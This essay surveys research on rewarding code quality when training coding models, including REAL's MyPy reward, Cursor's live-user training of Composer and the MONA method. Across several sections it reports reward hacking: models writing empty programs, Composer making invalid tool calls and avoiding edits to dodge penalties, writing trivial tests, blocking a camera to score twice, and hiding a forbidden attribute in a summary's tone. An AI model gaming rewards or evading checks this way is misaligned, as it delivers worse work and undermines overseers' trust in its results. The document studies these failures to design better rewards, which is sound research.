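Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, present a method called REAL, which combines unit tests with static analysis. The reward for a program is

$$r = \alpha\, r_{\text{quality}} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{tests}}$$

Here $r_{\text{tests}}$ is the share of unit tests the program passes, and $r_{\text{quality}}$ is 1 if the analysis finds no defects and 0 if it finds any. REAL averages the two, so α is 0.5. A program that doesn't run gets −1.

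For maintainability, the analysis tool is MyPy, which checks the types of values in Python code without running it. It reports functions that don't declare their types and operations that can't work, such as dividing text by a number. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder models of three sizes on 2,038 short algorithmic problems and tested them on 519 others. They also trained versions on each half of the reward alone. These are the results for the largest model, which has 7 billion parameters:

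| Reward in training | Passes all tests | No MyPy warnings | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| Tests only | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| MyPy only | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| Tests and MyPy | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

Adding MyPy to the reward did not reduce this model's correctness. The alternatives worked less well. Prompting the model to write maintainable code raised the share of solutions without warnings to only 23.1%. Fine-tuning on clean solutions raised it to 86.9%, but the share of solutions that passed all tests fell to 52.6%.

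In the table, training on tests alone lowered the share of programs without warnings by only 0.8 points, or four programs out of 519, but it missed an improvement of 77 points. The small drop is weak evidence that good habits survive, because the model rarely declared types before training, so the share had little room to fall.

MyPy also barely measures how abstract code is. The three shop functions with the pasted parsing rule could pass without a warning if they declared their types. Because MyPy provided both the reward and the final grade, the 92.3% shows only that the model learned to pass MyPy's checks.

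Rewarding quality alone can make a model's code less correct. In early experiments on another dataset, a model learned to write empty programs or only comments, which contain no defects. In the main experiment, when MyPy was the only reward, the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, wrote programs without warnings 99.8% of the time, but the share of its programs that passed all tests fell from 19.7% to 4.4%. Under the same reward, the 7-billion-parameter model's correctness fell by only 2.5 percentage points.

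Averaging the two rewards leaves some of this incentive in place. If an empty file counts as a program that runs, it scores 0.5, the same as a program that passes every test but forgets one type declaration. Masud and colleagues advise developers, where possible, to reward secondary goals only when the code works. Under that rule, the empty file would score zero, but the model would learn nothing about quality from tasks it can't yet solve.

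### A good habit that test rewards removed

Yao and colleagues also tested security, which training on tests alone made much worse. In one set of tasks, the model writes programs that look things up in a database. An unsafe program pastes the user's input directly into the query, so an attacker can type in their own commands (SQL injection). A safe program puts placeholders in the query and passes the input separately. Both can return the same results for ordinary inputs, so ordinary tests don't distinguish them.

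The table below gives the number of correct programs in which the researchers' analysis tool found no injection flaw, out of all the correct programs. Each model attempted 85 test tasks, and the counts follow from the published percentages:

| Model size | No extra training | Tests only | Tests and security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 17 of 35 | 2 of 66 | 59 of 65 |
| 3 billion | 23 of 51 | 5 of 73 | 72 of 72 |
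| 7 billion | 50 of 55 | 3 of 74 | 73 of 73 |

The largest model wrote safe queries by default, but training on tests alone almost eliminated them. The number of safe, correct programs fell from 50 to 3, so a shift towards harder tasks can't explain the change.

This is the clearest evidence so far that test rewards can remove a good coding practice the tests don't check. All three models changed in the same direction, which suggests that something in training pushed them that way rather than that they drifted at random, though they belong to one model family and trained on the same tasks. The source of that pressure is unclear. Before the extra training, 50 of the 7-billion-parameter model's 75 safe programs were correct, compared with 5 of its 10 unsafe ones, so unsafe code had no obvious advantage at the start. Safe code was also more common, so the result can't be explained by training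 favouring common answers.

On another set of 164 security tasks, however, training the 7-billion-parameter model on tests alone raised the number of correct programs without a detected flaw from 18 to 47. Both sets consist of short programs written by small models, and choosing a safe query is much simpler than designing a good abstraction.

### Style rewards and learned judges

Commercial developers can reward a wider range of behaviour than a tool like MyPy detects. Besides using the style and communication rewards mentioned earlier, Cursor penalised Composer 2 for bad habits such as making a to-do list and leaving items unfinished, and added rewards to discourage unwanted behaviour that appeared during training. This works for faults that people notice. Cursor's account doesn't compare Composer 2 with a version trained without these rewards, so it is hard to say how much they improved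 the code.

One way to score style automatically is with a reward model, a second model that learns from comparisons which of two programs is better. *Themis* (2026) introduces reward models that judge code by several criteria, and a benchmark for testing such models. The benchmark covers eight programming languages and five criteria: correctness, speed, memory use, security, and readability and maintainability. Some of the comparisons come from GitHub commits, where a developer's change implies a preference for the new version of the code.

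A reward model of this kind could detect problems that no simple rule describes, such as a misleading name or a helper function that does two unrelated jobs. The benchmark measures how often a reward model picks the better of two existing programs. Training is a harder test, because the agent writes new programs and is reinforced for whichever ones score highest. If the reward model slightly overvalues comments, for example, the agent may learn to write far too many.

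Language models also vary in how well they judge code. Kadam cites a study in which one model's readability scores for Python code had almost no correlation with people's ratings (a correlation of 0.02). In his own experiments, another model's scores correlated well with his ratings (0.79). He warns that model judges may prefer longer code, while rewards based only on static analysis tend to favour short or empty code.

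Simple numerical measures have similar problems. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, warns that a model may learn to split code into artificially small functions to game a complexity metric. It mentions this only as an example and gives no data.

In the earlier erosion example, splitting one tangled function in two brought both halves under the limit without making the code easier to follow. If the argument against test rewards is right, agents trained on them write too few helper functions. A reward based on complexity could lead agents to write too many, and counting helpers would make that look like an improvement.

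### Learning from what users keep

Users can judge an edit in the project where they need it. Jackson and colleagues describe how Cursor uses these judgments to train its Composer model. Cursor releases a version, collects billions of tokens of user interactions with it, converts users' responses into rewards and updates the model. The new version replaces the old one if it passes Cursor's own evaluations. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

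In a test with live users of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often after this training. Users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the model responded 10.3% faster. The faster responses may have pleased users. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error.

Whether users keep an edit is closer to what maintainers care about than whether it passes tests. A user who finds an edit confusing may rewrite or delete it. But this feedback usually arrives within an hour, long before most maintenance begins. A pasted copy of the price-parsing rule could stay in the shop's code for years until a supplier changes its format. Bad code can also last longer than good code if developers are afraid to change it.

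Composer exploited the reward in two ways, one of which involved invalid tool calls. Cursor originally discarded any attempt that contained an invalid call, so the model learned to make them on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores −1 and the model has a 20% chance of succeeding. An attempt with only valid calls then has an expected reward of −0.6, while one with an invalid call is discarded and isn't penalized. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

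Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it didn't write. The share of responses containing edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward. The same incentive could discourage refactoring, because refactoring is riskier than a small local change and users often don't request it.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training, because real users complain when the model doesn't help them. That is true of broken tool calls and endless questions, but users are less likely to complain about a missing abstraction, because many won't notice it until much later.

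### Paying for expected later value

A reward could also include a forecast of how useful a piece of work will be. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose this for a different problem, in which an agent uses one step to set up a way of cheating at a later one. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours actions that increase the current reward plus all expected later rewards. MONA replaces the later rewards with a reviewer's estimate of how useful the current action will be:

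$$\text{ordinary: } r_i+\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}r_j\right] \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_i+v_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for step *i*, γ reduces the weight of later rewards, and $v_i$ is the reviewer's estimate, which may come from a person or a model. Later rewards don't affect the training of the current step, so the agent gains nothing from a secret plan to increase them. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future in ways the reviewer understands and approves of.

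Per-task training already ignores rewards from later tasks. If we treat each task as one step, MONA would add the reviewer's estimate of how much a change helps with later tasks. In the earlier example, pasting code earned 0.07 more reward than refactoring, but refactoring raised the chance of passing the next task by 0.10. A reviewer who estimated this benefit correctly would put refactoring 0.03 ahead, while one who recognised only half of it would leave pasting 0.02 ahead.

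Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three simple settings, one of which involved programming. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote tests for a problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Another model rewarded tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to earn a high reward by writing very simple tests that were easy to pass, but its code did badly on better, hidden tests. The version trained with MONA earned a lower reward but wrote code that worked better.

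This setup was artificial because the model already programmed well, and the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. In the other two experiments, a model judged loan applications without being allowed to consider nationality, and an agent on a small grid could score twice by blocking the camera that was meant to end the task after its first success. MONA prevented the multi-step cheating in both. None of the three experiments measured code structure, so they don't show whether a reviewer's approval would teach an agent to write better abstractions.

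MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, a model could still hard-code the expected answers. An agent might also learn to write patches that look well designed to the reviewer but aren't. In the grid experiment, the agent trained with MONA behaved less reliably when the reviewer's estimates were less accurate.

Another option is to base the first agent's reward on how well a second agent completes a follow-up task on the same code. This would measure maintainability more directly than a reviewer's opinion, but MONA's reviewer isn't supposed to use outcomes like this. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on the decisions of a second, fixed model, the first model learned to pass on the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary. A coding agent could similarly learn to write code or comments that help only the particular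 agent that comes next. Varying the follow-up tasks and the second agent would make this harder.

Farquhar and colleagues say MONA is probably unnecessary for current systems and recommend better monitoring first. Their advice is about cheating, so it doesn't rule out using a reviewer to reward good design.

### Do the gains show up on other measures?

Kadam's review of training methods found that researchers often grade a model with the same tool or judge that supplied the reward, which can hide serious problems. In one study Kadam cites, human reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that satisfied a static-analysis tool. In another, almost empty output received a perfect score on a common maintainability index.

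Kadam then trained two Gemma 4 models himself, using GRPO and a reward for programs that passed the tests and had no analyser findings. He compared them with best-of-*n* sampling, the method described earlier in which the original model writes several programs and a ranking based largely on static analysis picks one. To match the budgets, Kadam also let the trained models write four programs and picked the best in the same way:

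| Model and measure | Original, one attempt | Original, best of four | Trained, best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31B: issues per 1,000 lines | 26.5 | 19.2 | 12.9 |
| 31B: judge's score (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 4.48 | 4.51 |
| 26B: issues per 1,000 lines | 28.9 | 20.7 | 14.0 |
| 26B: judge's score (1 to 5) | 3.96 | 4.27 | 4.44 |

Including code quality in the reward removed about another third of the issues that the analysers count. Ratings from the judge, another language model, showed no clear improvement for the larger model and a slight one for the smaller model. Human raters scored the trained models' code only 0.07 points higher, with a margin of error of about 0.26. Most of the extra gain therefore appeared only in the issue count, which the reward targeted.

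The larger model also became less accurate on HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval. It solved 88.3% of the problems after training, compared with 94.0% for best-of-four sampling from the original model. Its accuracy didn't drop on problems from programming contests held after its training data ended, so the drop on HumanEval+ may be due more to the benchmark than to the model's ability.

Best-of-*n* sampling needs several attempts at every request, which is expensive if each attempt is a long agent run. Training is paid for only once, and all of Kadam's fine-tuning together cost $5,900. When he compared ten published training methods, including REAL, on one model, seven beat a single attempt by the original model on every quality measure they targeted. Three did so against the best of two attempts, and none did so against the best of about four. These counts ignore margins of error,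 but they suggest that a quality reward improves code about as much as one or two extra attempts.

Experts in Robeyns and Aitchison's experiment clearly preferred code from the quality-rewarded model, but Kadam's human raters saw little difference. The choice of baseline also explains this gap. Robeyns and Aitchison compared versions trained with and without the quality reward, whereas Kadam's baseline already used analyser findings to choose among four programs, which left less for training to improve.

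### Quality across thirteen models

Kadam's finding that more capable models write more maintainable code is based on strong correlations. Across the thirteen models, the share of new contest problems a model solved had a correlation of −0.96 with its number of maintainability issues per 1,000 lines and 0.90 with the judge's score. On larger tasks, models that solved more of DeepSWE 1.1 also had lower erosion on SlopCodeBench (a correlation of −0.97). Three much weaker models in the group make these correlations stronger than they would be among the leading models alone.

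The difference in quality is also modest. Claude Opus 5.5 had 21.4 issues per 1,000 lines on a single attempt, and the far weaker gpt-oss-120b had 29.2. A quality reward can change this number more than a large difference in capability does. With four attempts each, the trained 31B Gemma model had fewer issues than Claude Opus 5.5 (12.9 against 15.3), but the judge rated the code from Opus higher (4.73 against 4.51). The judge was Opus, so it may have favoured its own style, but the disagreement shows that a targeted reward can easily make a model look better on one measure than on another.

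The speed of the models' code hardly improved with capability, and its correlation with contest results was only 0.22 on Kadam's main measure. If more capable models automatically improved at everything the tests ignore, their code should also have become faster. The rise in maintainability may therefore have a more specific cause, such as style rewards like Cursor's, but Kadam's data aren't enough to identify it.

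### How cheap is better quality?

Models need little training to write better code when a tool can reliably detect the improvement. Training on about 2,000 problems taught a small model to declare types. Models trained on both tests and security wrote safe database queries, while those trained on tests alone rarely did. This supports the original argument's central point that a model's code can fall short on whatever the reward leaves out. It also means developers can prevent this kind of damage while still rewarding passed tests.

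Abstraction is harder to reward because the right choice depends on how the code will change. A penalty for duplicated code would encourage an agent to merge three copies of the price rule into `parse_price`, even if refunds and tax would soon need different rules. A penalty for large patches would discourage the merge, even if the copies belonged together.

Rewarding code quality therefore gives agents new ways to earn reward without writing better code. Known examples include writing empty programs, avoiding edits, and producing code that satisfies an analyser but doesn't look better to people. Because the reward favours these behaviours, more training can make them worse. Kadam recommends judging the result with a measure that wasn't part of the reward. For abstraction, the most useful measure would be whether programmers or other agents can complete new tasks on the code, with those tasks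 kept out of training.
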